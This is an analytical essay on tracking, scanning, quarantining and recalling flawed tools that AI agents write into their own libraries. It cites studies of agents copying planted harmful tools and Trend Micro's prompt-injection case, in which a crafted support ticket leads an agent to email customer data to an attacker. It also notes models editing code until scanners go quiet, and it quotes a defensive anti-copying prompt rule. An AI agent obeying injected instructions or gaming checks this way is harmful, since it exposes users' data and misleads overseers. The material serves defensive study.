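npm and PyPI get most of their provenance automatically from the release workflow. With copied code, the record has usually depended on the person doing the copying. Stack Overflow's licence requires anyone who reuses a snippet to credit the original post. In *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, published in 2019, Sebastian Baltes and Stephan Diehl estimated that programmers had credited at most a quarter of the Java snippets they copied. Almost half of the developers they surveyed admitted copying without credit, and about two-thirds didn't know about the licence and what it required.

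People were legally required to keep this record but mostly didn't, perhaps because it was extra work with no immediate benefit to them. Records were no more common for whole files. A study by He and colleagues found a recorded origin for only 4.3% of the copies it examined.

Skill registries have a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues found that a skill's header can hold its name, description, category and compatibility requirements, but usually not its origin. Registries also don't track copies.

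Some systems keep information that helps detect changes to a tool. Hermes can check whether an installed skill still matches the version the user downloaded, and the public registry for Model Context Protocol servers keeps successive versions of a server's entry. But neither identifies other tools that an agent wrote after reading the original.

Comparing hashes can make up for some of the missing records, but only for exact copies. In Zhu and colleagues' collection, this comparison found 20,016 redundant skills, about a quarter of the 81,427 that their clone detector found.

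### A record for a tool that an agent wrote

An agent program can create the record automatically, because it already handles the prompt, the search results and the tests. For `unpack_archive`, the record might look like this:

```
name:             unpack_archive
content hash:     sha256:4b1f...09c2
created:          2026-11-12 09:41 UTC
model:            example-model, version 2026-10-01
agent program:    example-agent 3.2
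task:             restore the agent's own backup (run 1182)
shown to model:   read_table   sha256:a07c...  search score 0.47
                  list_folder  sha256:77e0...  search score 0.44
calls:            none
derived from:     no match found
tests:            3 of 3 passed; ordinary file names only
scans:            none
kept because:     task succeeded
reviewed by:      nobody
```

The content hash identifies this exact text, so the record can't be mistaken for one describing a later rewrite with the same name. The entries for other tools need hashes too, because `read_table` may have changed since the model read it. Recording the model's version helps an owner find tools with the same flaw but no common ancestor, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The record should include the agent program because it also affects how often a model's code is secure.

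The recorded task shows what the tool was written to do. `unpack_archive` was written to open trusted backups, and someone who later wants to use it on files from the web can see that this is a different use. However, a task description may contain private information, so the owner may have to shorten it before sharing the tool.

The test entry should list the inputs as well as the result, because "passed" alone doesn't show whether anyone tried a hostile archive. For `serve_folder`, the entry should also name the program that sent the requests, since an ordinary web client can make an unsafe server look safe.

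Li explains that ordinary version control isn't enough because it shows who changed a file and when, but not which run or test justified keeping the change. With that information, an owner can repeat the decision when a better test becomes available. Li's proposed format for skill records includes a lineage field that shows which version replaces which, and this helps owners undo bad changes. One system in the survey, PSN, reverses a revision if success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20%. But a field that only records replacements wouldn't connect `restore_snapshot` to `unpack_archive`, because `restore_snapshot` doesn't replace it.

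Nobody can verify such a record by generating the tool again, because a model will often write different code for the same task. The record is therefore only as reliable as the program that made it. SLSA's Level 3 requires the build service, rather than the build itself, to generate or verify each field of the provenance record. Similarly, the program that runs the agent should write the record and store it where the agent can't edit it.

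### "Shown to the model" and "derived from"

Even an accurate list of the tools shown to the model can be weak evidence of where a new tool came from. Voyager puts five programs in the prompt for every task, whether or not they are useful. In a test by Wu and colleagues on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Pro saw a planted tool in 66.8% of the tasks but repeated its pattern in only 38.6% of those, even though the planted tools were designed to be imitated. Counting every tool written with a planted one in view as its descendant would have overstated the number of descendants by a factor of about 2.6.

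Including the search score makes the list more informative. In the main test of 153 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the pattern in 36% of cases where the planted tool was a weak match for the task, with a score of 0.40 to 0.45, and in 71% of cases where the score was 0.55 to 0.60.

Recording a tool as "derived from" another requires evidence from the new tool itself. A call is easy to establish because the called tool's name appears in the code. If the new tool merely resembles one the model had just read, imitation is likely, but the model might have written the same code anyway. The owner could test this by running the task several times with the older tool left out of the prompt. If the new versions usually include the path check that the first version lacked, the older tool probably influenced the first version.

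The agent program could also prompt the model to list the tools it used as examples. Agents in Sun and colleagues' experiment often pointed to similar code nearby. But a model's account of its reasons may be wrong, and a record based on that account again relies on the code's author to report its sources, as credit for Stack Overflow snippets did.

It is therefore best to keep the two lists separate. The longer list, of tools shown to the model, helps in deciding what to check after someone finds a flaw. It may miss a tool the agent read by opening a file directly, so the program should log those reads too.

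### Keeping new tools out of reach until someone signs them

Wu and colleagues propose a stricter use of signatures, which divides the library in two. The agent searches only the first part, where a curator has signed every tool. Anything the agent writes goes into the second part, called quarantine. This sets $q$, the number of retrievals in the formula for the reproduction number, to zero for the agent's own tools.

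They prove that if $s'$ is a harmful tool that the agent wrote in an earlier round, and $R(x, L_t)$ is the set of tools the search returns for task $x$, then

$$\Pr[s' \in R(x, L_t)] \leq \text{negl}(\lambda).$$

Here $\lambda$ measures the strength of the signature system, and $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ is a probability small enough to ignore. The proof relies on search results never including a tool without a valid signature. To get a valid signature, the agent would have to forge one or reuse the signature from an identical signed tool. A secure signature system makes forgery practically impossible. Reuse fails because the curator logs where each approved tool is stored, and the duplicate's location isn't in the log.

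The proof doesn't use the fact that the tool is harmful, so it covers accidental flaws just as well. It does rely on several assumptions:

- The agent can't obtain the signing key, change the log or persuade the curator to sign its tools.
- No tool leaves quarantine during the period in question.
- The model never sees quarantined tools in any other way, such as through error messages or summaries of past work.

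The last assumption may be hard to meet for a coding agent that can open any file on the computer, so a library would need to store quarantined tools where the agent has no permission to read them.

The gate also can't stop agents from imitating the flawed `unpack_archive` if it is already among the signed tools, though the new flawed tools wouldn't serve as examples for later ones. And it can't prevent a new tool from doing damage in the task it was written for, because the agent runs the tool before anyone reviews it.

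### What review costs

Under the theorem's assumptions, the agent can never reuse anything it has written, including its good tools. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits an agent meant to improve itself. They suggest that a curator could review quarantined tools and move the sound ones into the searchable part of the library. The guarantee would then no longer hold, and safety would depend on how often the curator makes mistakes.

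npm has a similar arrangement for public packages. A maintainer can upload a release and approve it later, and since September 2026 npm has allowed approval only after a malware scan, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). A scan for malicious code may well pass a package that merely lacks a path check.

The review workload depends on how many tools the agent writes. Verdi and colleagues' review of C++ snippets took about 25 minutes per snippet. At that rate, the Yunjue agent's 97 tools would take about 40 hours to review, which seems manageable for a library that served 2,500 questions. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro added 64 harmful tools in about half an hour, and reviewing those alone would take about 27 hours. While a tool waits for review, the agent may write it again for the next task, which adds to the queue.

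A curator's signature proves only that the curator approved a tool, and a curator can approve a flawed one. Imperfect review could still help considerably. In the earlier example, with 10 independent flawed tools per round and a reproduction number of 0.6, the number of flawed tools levelled off at 25 per round. If the curator missed half of all flawed tools, only five of the 10 would get through and the reproduction number would fall to 0.3, so flawed tools would level off at $5/(1-0.3)$, or about 7 per round.

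This calculation assumes that the curator's misses are random. A curator who doesn't know about path traversal would probably approve `unpack_archive`, `restore_snapshot` and every later tool with the same mistake, so the gate would make almost no difference for that flaw.

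## Scanning and review before storage and at reuse

A tool's record can show that the tool passed a security scan, but that entry is only as useful as the scan. Owners like scanning because it's fast enough to run on every new tool, while human review takes many minutes per tool. The main questions are how many flawed tools a scan misses, how many sound tools it flags by mistake, and whether a tool that passes will still be safe in a later task.

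### Following a file name through the code

Many static analysers search for a route from a source, where untrusted data enters a program, to a sink, an operation that is dangerous if an attacker controls its input. In `unpack_archive`, the source is the file name and the sink is the write:

```
for each file in archive:
    path = target_folder + "/" + file.name   # file.name is untrusted, so path is too
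    write file.contents to path              # untrusted path reaches a write: report
```

The analyser marks `file.name` as untrusted, then marks `path` because the program builds it from `file.name`. When `path` reaches the write, the analyser reports a possible path traversal. If the code first checks that `path` stays inside the target folder, and the analyser recognises the check, it removes the mark and reports nothing.

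Analysers differ in how far they can follow data. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ones. Bandit builds a tree of a Python program's structure and runs security checks on it. Semgrep compares code with written patterns. CodeQL stores the code in a database and can follow data from one function to another. If `unpack_archive` passed `path` to a separate function that did the writing, a pattern that covers only one function could miss the flaw, while CodeQL might still find it.

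All of this depends on lists of known sources, sinks and checks. If an agent reads archives through its own helper function, that function may be a source that isn't on any list. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such gaps on 50 memory leaks, flaws in which a program reserves memory and never releases it. CodeQL found three of the leaks at first, and 28 when the researchers gave it the names of each project's own functions for reserving and releasing memory.

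Static analysers can also miss a faulty check in a program. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) gives an example written by GPT-4o, which redirects visitors to another web page and tries to allow only addresses at example.com. The address `https://example.com@evil.com` may pass the check, although it leads to evil.com. Neither Semgrep nor CodeQL reported a problem.

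Stored tools are also harder to analyse because nobody knows who will supply the input. An analyser that treats archives as trusted because the agent wrote `unpack_archive` for its own backups will miss the flaw, but one that treats every input as untrusted will flag many tools that only ever handle the agent's own files.

### Detection rates on real flaws

Li, Jiang and colleagues ran their main test on 265 known vulnerabilities in real projects, including 49 cases of path traversal in Java. They compared traditional analysers with two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, which they asked to search the projects for flaws. They also tested IRIS, which uses a language model to identify sources and sinks for CodeQL.

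| Checker | Path traversal flaws found, of 49 | Warnings | Warnings that matched a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 6 (12%) | 2,075 | 0.3% |
| CodeQL | 16 (33%) | 199 | 8% |
| SpotBugs | 16 (33%) | 910 | 2% |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 23 (47%) | 305 | 8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 37 (76%) | 63 | 59% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 44 (90%) | 118 | 37% |

The agents found far more flaws with fewer warnings. Part of their lead may come from memorization, because these vulnerabilities are public and may appear in the models' training data. The figures in the last column may be too low for every checker, because a warning about a real but unlisted flaw counts as a false alarm.

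A second test avoids some of these problems. The researchers ran the same checkers on 24 active projects or parts of projects, mostly in versions newer than the models' training data. They searched three of these for path traversal. Two of Codex's seven warnings there were false, as were four of Claude Code's eight, 70% of CodeQL's 70 and 93% of Semgrep's 295. But Codex decided which warnings were false, including its own. The researchers checked 621 of its decisions across all the projects by hand and agreed with 94%. Nobody knows how many flaws the projects contained, so this test can't show how many the checkers missed.

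Claude Code did worse on other kinds of flaw. Across all types, 74% of its warnings in C and C++ projects and 82% of those in Java projects were false. An earlier comparison, *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025), found that two traditional analysers, CodeQL and SonarQube, raised a smaller proportion of false alarms than language models did. But on average, CodeQL found only 28% of the flaws and SonarQube only 19%.

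Both agents tended to miss flaws in long files. Most stored tools are short, so agents might miss fewer flaws in a tool library than they did in these projects.

### Scanning code that models wrote

Analysers do no better on programs written by models. Lunghi and colleagues generated Python programs with three models, kept those that worked, and compared warnings from Bandit and Semgrep with the results of separate security tests. On SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 programming tasks, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed a security test, depending on the model. The analysers flagged only 4% to 6% of the programs that failed.

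The analysers flagged more of the web applications from BaxBench, but their warnings did little to identify the insecure ones. Of the working applications by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, 41.0% were open to attack, compared with 38.6% of those flagged.

Firouzi and Ghafari report better results from 1,080 programs by GPT-4o. Reviewers checked each program for the one type of flaw its task was designed to provoke and found it in 39% of them. CodeQL detected 34% of the flawed programs, and 67% of the programs it flagged were flawed. Semgrep detected 54%, but only 52% of the programs it flagged were flawed. Despite these errors, Semgrep flagged about 40% of all the programs, close to the reviewers' 39%, so a total that looks right is poor evidence that a scanner works.

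Wu and colleagues tested Bandit on tools that agents had written and stored. It flagged 19% of the tools that did not contain the planted harmful code. They count these as false alarms, but Bandit also checks for ordinary coding mistakes, so some of those tools may have had accidental flaws. People can also evade the scanners used for published skills, and those scanners may not cover the tools that an agent writes itself.

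### EVOLVE's audit before storage

The best evidence on auditing an agent's own tools comes from EVOLVE, a system that writes small Python programs to check whether another agent's planned actions are dangerous. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, Yang, Liu and colleagues found that for DeepSeek and GPT-4o, more than 20% of the first versions of these programs were flawed on average, even though the instructions for writing them listed the flaws to avoid.

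EVOLVE therefore audits each tool before storing it. It runs the tool in an isolated environment, or has a model simulate the run, and then prompts a language model to check the code for ten types of flaw:

- writing outside the memory reserved for a value
- treating data as the wrong type
- injection of operating system commands
- injection of database commands
- injection of other instructions
- missing authentication for critical functions
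- access to other people's records through an identifier the user controls
- redirection to untrusted websites
- sensitive information in log files
- sensitive information stored unencrypted

If the model finds a flaw, it writes a report and repairs the tool. EVOLVE allows three rounds of repair and discards any tool that still fails. The share of tools with a flaw fell from 44.78% to 8.20% for DeepSeek on programming tasks and from 15.89% to 1.87% for GPT-4o on finance tasks.

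A language model also judged those results, using the same ten types, so part of the improvement could come from tools that pass the model's review but are still flawed. To test this, four security researchers who hadn't helped to build EVOLVE inspected 360 tools from before the repairs and 360 from after, without seeing the model's verdicts. Across the three sets of tasks, they found 86 flawed tools before the repairs (24%) and 26 after (7%), so the improvement was real. Before the repairs, the model had caught 74 of the 86 flawed tools and wrongly flagged 15 of the 274 sound ones.

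The model still flagged 25 of the 360 tools sampled after repair, although EVOLVE is meant to discard tools that fail. If it did discard those 25, six of the remaining 335 tools, or about 2%, would be ones the researchers had labeled as flawed.

These results apply only to the ten types, which don't include path traversal. The human reviewers used the same list, so their check can't reveal what the list leaves out. `unpack_archive` could therefore pass the whole process. The first two types on the list are mainly a problem in languages such as C, and they take places that could have gone to flaws more common in Python. An owner would do better to base the list on what the agent's tools handle, such as archives, file names and web addresses.

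### What a scanner's errors mean for 1,000 tools

Suppose a library has 1,000 tools, 100 of them flawed, and a scanner performs as well on them as it did in Firouzi and Ghafari's study. Their figures imply that CodeQL wrongly flags about 11% of sound programs and Semgrep about 32%. If $\pi$ is the share of tools with a flaw, $d$ the share of flawed tools that the scanner detects and $a$ the share of sound tools that it flags, then the share of flagged tools that are really flawed is

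$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}.$$

For CodeQL, the share of flagged tools that are actually flawed is $0.034 / (0.034 + 0.096)$, or about 26%. The share was higher in the study, at 67%, because 39% of the programs there were flawed, compared with 10% of these tools.

| Check | Flawed tools found | Flawed tools missed | Sound tools flagged | Flagged tools that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34 | 66 | 96 | 26% |
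| Semgrep | 54 | 46 | 287 | 16% |
| Flagged by either | 58 | 42 | 329 | 15% |
| Flagged by both | 30 | 70 | 55 | 35% |
| Audit by a model, as in EVOLVE | 86 | 14 | 49 | 64% |

The last row uses the rates from EVOLVE's human check, so it assumes that every flaw is one of the ten types. It is only roughly comparable with the other rows because it comes from different tools and reviewers.

Running both scanners helps little. Semgrep finds 30 of the 34 flawed tools that CodeQL finds, so adding CodeQL to Semgrep catches only four more. It also adds 42 false alarms. Two checks that work in different ways, such as an analyser and a test with a hostile archive, would probably overlap less.

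At the earlier pace of 25 minutes per tool, a person would need about 54 hours to examine the 130 tools that CodeQL flags, compared with about 417 hours for all 1,000. But the scan misses 66 flawed tools, which stay in the library with a clean result on their records.

Even a weak scanner could slow the spread of flaws. In the earlier example with 10 independent flawed tools per round, a scanner that caught 34% of flawed tools at random would lower the number eventually added per round from 25 to about 11. But scanners, like curators, tend to miss whole types of flaw. Suppose half of the independent flaws are of types that the scanner detects 68% of the time, and the other half are of types that it never detects. It would still catch 34% of the independent flaws, but the library would eventually gain about 14.5 flawed tools per round, about 2 with flaws of the detectable types and 12.5 with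 flaws of the undetectable types.

### Letting the model repair what the scanner flags

An owner could save the review time by sending each warning back to the model. Lunghi and colleagues tried this while the model was still writing, using Semgrep to check the code after each line. If Semgrep raised a warning, the test program deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the warning to the prompt, and let the model continue.

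The results depended on whether the warnings suited the task. On RiskyPy, a set of tasks chosen because analysers flag typical solutions, the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that were both working and secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. Two older Qwen models didn't improve significantly. On BaxBench, the most common warning was about a network setting that the tasks required. Despite instructions in the prompt to put the task first, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which left the server unreachable. DeepSeek's share of working and secure applications fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

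A tool can also stop triggering warnings without becoming safe. Lunghi and colleagues made 12 comparisons on RiskyPy between programs written with and without an analyser's guidance. With guidance, the share of working programs with no warnings rose significantly in all 12, but the share judged both working and secure rose significantly in only two. If an agent keeps revising a tool until the scanner reports nothing, that scanner no longer provides independent evidence that the tool is safe. The owner then needs a different check, preferably one that attacks the running tool.

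### A sound tool in the wrong task

Better scanning before storage would leave much of the problem unsolved. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, nearly half of the unsafe outcomes came from sound tools that the agent used unsafely. Lin and colleagues give the example of `upload_and_share_files`, a tool that an agent makes for a harmless task and later uses on sensitive data. A public link is fine for a brochure but not for a payroll file. Scanning the code alone can't detect the unsafe use, because the code is the same in both cases.

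Shao and colleagues propose two checks. Static analysis would examine a new tool before the agent stores it, and a language model would judge whether the tool is safe each time the agent reuses it in a new context. For `unpack_archive`, the judge could compare the new task with the tool's recorded purpose. A change in where the archives come from is a reason to review the tool again, even if the judge hadn't noticed the flaw earlier.

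No known study has tested this proposal, but two later works examine the problem it addresses. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) follows Shao and colleagues in measuring how often agents reuse tools unsafely. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tracks a skill from a malicious task into a new session, and repeats the same tasks with an agent that can't store skills. A test of the second check would need a similar comparison.

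EVOLVE comes closest to checking tools at reuse. When it finds a stored tool similar to a new one, it merges the two and audits the result again, taking the new task into account. But Yang and colleagues didn't measure the effect of this second audit separately.

Another of their experiments shows that such a judge could fail by flagging almost everything, which would leave an agent with little to reuse. They gave GPT-4o 252 records of agents at work and asked it to decide, without any tools, whether each planned action was safe. It caught 98% of the unsafe cases, but the reported rates imply that it also flagged 91 of the 97 safe ones. When GPT-4o could use EVOLVE's stored safety tools, it still flagged 53 of the safe records. EVOLVE's full process reached 94% accuracy on records of the same kind, so a more careful check can do much better than a single question to a model, though EVOLVE's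 process needs several model calls for most cases.

The owner could reduce both the work and the false alarms by running the second check only when something relevant changes. If `unpack_archive` restores the agent's own backups every night, checking it again each time adds little. A new source of files, a new kind of data or a new destination for the output would be a better reason to check. The agent program can detect some of these changes by comparing the new task with the tool's record, but it may not detect that a familiar kind of file now contains medical data.

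### Telling the agent to distrust stored code

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes even less work. In Wu and colleagues' main test, a four-line instruction against copying kept the share of tasks that added a harmful tool to 1.8% or less. Their highest figure with the instruction, 6.7%, was one case among 15 tasks. The instruction also worked in two other agent programs, OpenHands and Claude Code, where the rate was at most 0.7%.

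The agent was instructed to distrust passages in a stored tool with orders to copy them unchanged, and to refuse to reproduce them. Wu and colleagues tried several wordings, and the rate stayed near zero with those that included the refusal but rose towards its original level without it. The agents seem to have responded to that specific warning rather than becoming more careful about stored code in general.

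`unpack_archive` contains no such passage, so an agent could follow the instruction and still repeat the loop that lacks the check.

Shao and colleagues tested a more general instruction on agents that learn from stored records of past work, telling them to treat the records as references and make their own decision in each case. With this instruction, one coding agent refused 66.9% of harmful requests, up from 54.4%, but it had refused 99.4% before it had any records. In a separate test in which past success encouraged bad decisions, such as unnecessary refunds, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Most of the harm remained in both tests, and neither test involved imitating flawed code.

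An instruction aimed at accidental flaws would have to specify what the agent should check, for example that every path from an archive stays inside the target folder, even if the stored examples omit that check. The owner would therefore need to know the type of flaw in advance. Even then the benefit might be small, since hints about the relevant CWE type barely helped in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Researchers could test this by adding such an instruction to some runs of the three-library experiment described earlier.

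## Deprecation, recall and repair of flawed tools

Some flaws will get past every check, and people may discover them only after other tools depend on the flawed code. Package registries offer several ways to withdraw a bad release, but most change little for people who already use it.

### What withdrawal does to existing users

Suppose the maintainer of `archive-kit` has released a repaired version, 1.4.2, and wants people to stop using 1.4.1. On npm, the maintainer can deprecate 1.4.1. Anyone who installs it then sees a message, which can recommend another version or package (npm, *Deprecating and undeprecating packages or package versions*), but the installation still succeeds. If the maintainer deprecates the whole package, npm also removes it from the search results on its website.

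If a maintainer yanks a release on PyPI, pip skips it unless a project pins that exact version. In that case, pip installs it with a warning, so a pin like the one in `backup-tool` would keep the flawed version in use.

A security advisory is a public notice that lists the affected versions and, usually, the fixed one. It doesn't change the package. It helps people who read it or use a warning service such as Dependabot.

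Deleting a package is the harshest option, because projects that need it can no longer install it. npm advises against deletion. According to *Studying Dependency Maintenance Practices Through the Mining of Data from npm Packages*, left-pad's author caused significant downtime on major websites by removing the 11-line package from npm.

| Action | Effect on a computer that has the flawed version | Effect on a new installation of that version |
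|---|---|---|
| npm deprecation | None | Works, with a message |
| PyPI yanking | None | Works only if the project pins that version |
| Security advisory | None, though a scanner may warn the user | Works, perhaps with a warning |
| Deletion | None | Fails |

### How users respond to warnings

*Deprecation of packages and releases in software ecosystems* (Cogo, Oliva and Hassan, 2021) examined npm as of May 2019. Maintainers had deprecated only 3.2% of releases, but 27% of packages with dependencies relied directly on at least one deprecated release, and 54% did so indirectly.

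Just 40 releases accounted for half of the direct use. Maintainers had named a replacement for each one, and users had had at least six months to switch. About 41% of users switched when the replacement was a newer release of the same package, half of them within 22 days, but fewer than 6% switched when it was a different package.

Much of this difference probably comes from automatic updates, which can't switch a project to a different package. For the same reason, an owner who repairs `unpack_archive` should keep its name, so every tool that calls it gets the repair.

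More than a third of the deprecation messages gave no reason, so users couldn't tell whether a release had a dangerous flaw or its author had just renamed the package. Warnings about indirect dependencies also didn't show which direct dependency had brought in the deprecated release.

Announcing that a package is no longer supported seems to prompt more projects to remove it. In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues followed 2,288 active GitHub projects that depended on a popular npm package whose maintainers had stopped work on it between 2015 and 2020. By September 2023, only 419 (18%) had removed the package, after an average of 13.5 months. At any given time, projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove a package if its maintainers had announced the end of support as if they had stopped without notice.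 Maintainers who make such announcements may differ in other ways, so the notice may not explain the whole difference.

Projects responded better to security fixes. When a fix required them to change a version constraint, 44% installed it, after an average of 8.5 months. Miller and colleagues left out projects that could get the fix automatically, so the share of all projects that received it was higher.

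People also keep installing software after its maintainers withdraw it. One example is a reference server that Anthropic published to demonstrate the Model Context Protocol. It lets agents query PostgreSQL databases and was meant to allow only reading, so it ran each query inside a read-only transaction. But Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) showed that a query could begin with `COMMIT;`, which ends the transaction early, and then delete every table.

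Anthropic corrected the code on GitHub on May 29, 2025, and archived the server the same day, but never published the correction on npm. In August 2025, the flawed npm package still had 21,000 downloads a week, or about 91,000 a month. Pauly reports in *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs* that the monthly figure had reached 312,391 by about April 2026. Automated tests download packages repeatedly, so these figures don't show how many people use the server or connect it to important data.

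Many users may not know that Anthropic has archived the PostgreSQL server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Datadog describes the server's npm package as deprecated, but Pauly says its npm page had no such notice. In April 2026, the README for the official MCP servers listed the PostgreSQL server as archived but still included it in a sample configuration for readers to copy.

Even people who know about the archiving may not know about the flaw. Pauly, who sells a competing product and so had a reason to point out faults, examined the code and wrote that the read-only transaction would stop an agent from deleting a table, months after Datadog had demonstrated that it would not.

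### The archived SQLite server

Anthropic archived its reference server for SQLite, another database system, on the same day. This server also had an SQL injection flaw because it inserted text from users directly into database commands, as the security company Trend Micro describes in *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*.

In Trend Micro's example, customers submit support tickets through a web form. An attacker writes a ticket whose text ends the database entry early and adds a second one, marked "open", with instructions for an AI agent. The agent that handles open tickets then reads these instructions, trusts them because they come from the company's own database, and emails customer data to the attacker.

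Trend Micro reported the flaw on June 11, 2025. Anthropic replied that the server was an archived demonstration and the flaw was therefore "out of scope". Trend Micro acknowledges that Anthropic had clearly labelled the code unsuitable for production. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* also excludes the reference servers from vulnerability reporting.

Trend Micro says that people had forked or copied the server more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it, but the number of vulnerable installations could be much lower or higher. The SQLite server shared a GitHub repository with about 20 others, and GitHub counts forks of a whole repository. A directory page, MCP Servers' *Sqlite*, shows 5,900 forks for that repository, so Trend Micro's figure probably counts copies of the whole collection. Many of the people who made those copies may never have run the SQLite server. The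 figure also leaves out anyone who installed the server from PyPI or pasted its code elsewhere.

Since then, at least one developer has repaired a derived version. In a forum post, *SQLite MCP Server (Upgraded)* (2025), the developer announced a release that separates user input from database commands and said new tests confirmed the repair. In May 2026, PyPI still offered version 0.5.0 of Anthropic's own package for download. The package's page, PyPI's *SQLite MCP Server*, had a notice that the project was archived, but it also showed valid provenance from the official repository, which could reassure someone who didn't know about the flaw.

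Anthropic still maintains its Git server, which had a command injection flaw and a path traversal flaw. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that version 2025.12.17 fixed both. Users could get the repair by updating, but users of the SQLite server had to change the code themselves or find someone else's repaired version.

### Recalling a flaw from a library of five tools

The owner of a private library can go further than a registry and recall a flaw, which means finding and repairing every tool that has it. Suppose the owner learns about the flaw in `unpack_archive`. The library has four other tools:

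- `fetch_dataset` calls `unpack_archive`.
- `import_plugins` contains a copy of its loop, which the owner once pasted in by hand.
- `restore_snapshot` is an imitation, written by the model after reading `unpack_archive`.
- `save_attachments` saves files from emails. It has no connection with `unpack_archive`, and it checks every path.

The recall could then proceed as follows:

1. Stop retrieval. The owner removes `unpack_archive` from search results, so the model can't imitate it again, and blocks it from running. Hiding it from the search isn't enough, because `fetch_dataset` calls it by name. The owner keeps the text somewhere the agent can't read it, because the next steps need it for comparison.
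2. Follow the calls. The owner lists every direct and indirect caller of `unpack_archive`. Here the list contains only `fetch_dataset`.
3. Follow the lineage. The records show which tools the model wrote with `unpack_archive` in its prompt. This leads to `restore_snapshot`, and the owner then looks for tools written with `restore_snapshot` in view.
4. Search for clones. This finds `import_plugins`, which has no useful record. It also finds `save_attachments`, whose loop differs from the flawed one mainly by the added check. The owner should repeat the search with the text of `restore_snapshot`, because a copy of the imitation may look little like the original.
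5. Test each candidate. The owner runs all five tools in an isolated environment on files with hostile names. `save_attachments` passes and the others fail.
6. Repair or rewrite. The owner adds the missing check to `unpack_archive`, which also fixes `fetch_dataset`. In `import_plugins`, the owner replaces the pasted loop with a call to the repaired tool, so that a future repair will reach both. `restore_snapshot` handles a different archive format and gets its own check.
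7. Keep the test. The library runs it on the repaired tools before making them available again, and later on every new or changed tool that writes files under names chosen by someone else.

The results look like this:

| Tool | Found through | First test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| `unpack_archive` | The original report | Fails | Add the check |
| `fetch_dataset` | Calls | Fails | None of its own |
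| `import_plugins` | Clone search | Fails | Call the repaired tool |
| `restore_snapshot` | Lineage | Fails | Add the check |
| `save_attachments` | Clone search | Passes | None |

An owner who followed only the calls would have missed two of the four unsafe tools, while repairing every clone without testing would have wasted time on a safe one. In a larger library, an owner could spend most of the time on false leads. For example, most of the related skills that Zhu and colleagues found through clone links didn't share the security-related pattern of the skill they started from.

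Repairing the tools doesn't undo the damage they have already caused. A hostile archive could have replaced other tools in the library, so the owner should also check each tool against the content hash in its record.

### A test that will catch the next version

A regression test checks that an old fault hasn't come back. For tools that unpack archives, it could look like this:

```
for name in ["../../library/read_table", "../inbox_old/report.csv"]:
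    archive = new archive with a file called name
    run the tool on archive, with target folder /test/work/inbox
    fail if any file outside /test/work/inbox is new or changed

archive = new archive with a file called "report.csv"
run the tool on archive, with the same target folder
fail if /test/work/inbox/report.csv is missing
```

The first file name is the attack from the original example. The second catches a common mistake in the repair, a check that accepts any path beginning with `/test/work/inbox`. That check would stop the first attack but allow the second, because `/test/work/inbox_old/report.csv` begins with the same characters. The last part of the test makes sure that the tool still unpacks ordinary archives, since a tool that rejected every archive would pass the other two parts.

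A regression test usually covers one function, but in an agent's library the next tool with the same flaw may have a new name, take its inputs in a different order or expect a TAR file. The test therefore has to cover every tool that does the same kind of work, whatever its name. The library's owner can make this easier by requiring all archive tools to accept the same inputs, so that one test can run on all of them.

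### Do agents retire unsafe tools themselves?

Some agents already remove stored skills without being asked, though usually to keep the library useful. Li's survey describes early systems, including Voyager, that only add or refine skills, so their libraries keep growing. Large libraries can make it harder for an agent to find the right skill. In one experiment in the survey, performance dropped sharply once a library had more than about 64 to 128 skills. Many skills also contribute little. In another test, 39 of 49 public software engineering skills brought no improvement, and three made results worse.

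Later systems therefore merge similar skills, lower their search ranking or delete them. SkillOps, for example, maintains skills like ordinary software and can merge, repair or retire a skill, or add a check to it. Other systems remove a skill when its measured usefulness falls below a set level.

Retiring tools sooner could slow the spread of a flaw, because agents would have fewer chances to imitate each flawed tool. In the earlier example, `unpack_archive` stayed in the library for five rounds, was retrieved four times per round, and had a reproduction number of 1.1. Retiring it after two rounds would lower that number to $0.11 \times 8 \times 0.5 = 0.44$.

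A library that retires tools that go unused or fail would probably keep `unpack_archive`, because agents use it often and it nearly always works. Removing unused harmless tools could even help its flaw spread, as it helped the planted tools spread in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

Li also compares when systems check their skills. Security checks, which are mainly designed to detect attacks, run when an agent writes a skill or is about to use one, and can lead to quarantine or review. Regular checks of skills already in the library look at quality, structure or success on recent tasks. The comparison covers work up to May 2026 and lists no system that regularly rechecks stored skills for security and retires the unsafe ones, although quarantining a skill when an agent is about to use it could have a similar effect. An owner could fill this gap by running every new regression test on the whole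 library as well as on new tools.

### What a recall can cost

Blocking `unpack_archive` also stops `fetch_dataset` and any task that depends on it. If the owner can't repair `unpack_archive` quickly, it can run temporarily with permission to write only inside the target folder. Backups and downloads then continue to work, and a hostile file name can't make the tool write to the rest of the library. The operating system has to enforce this limit, because the tool's own code can't be trusted to do so.

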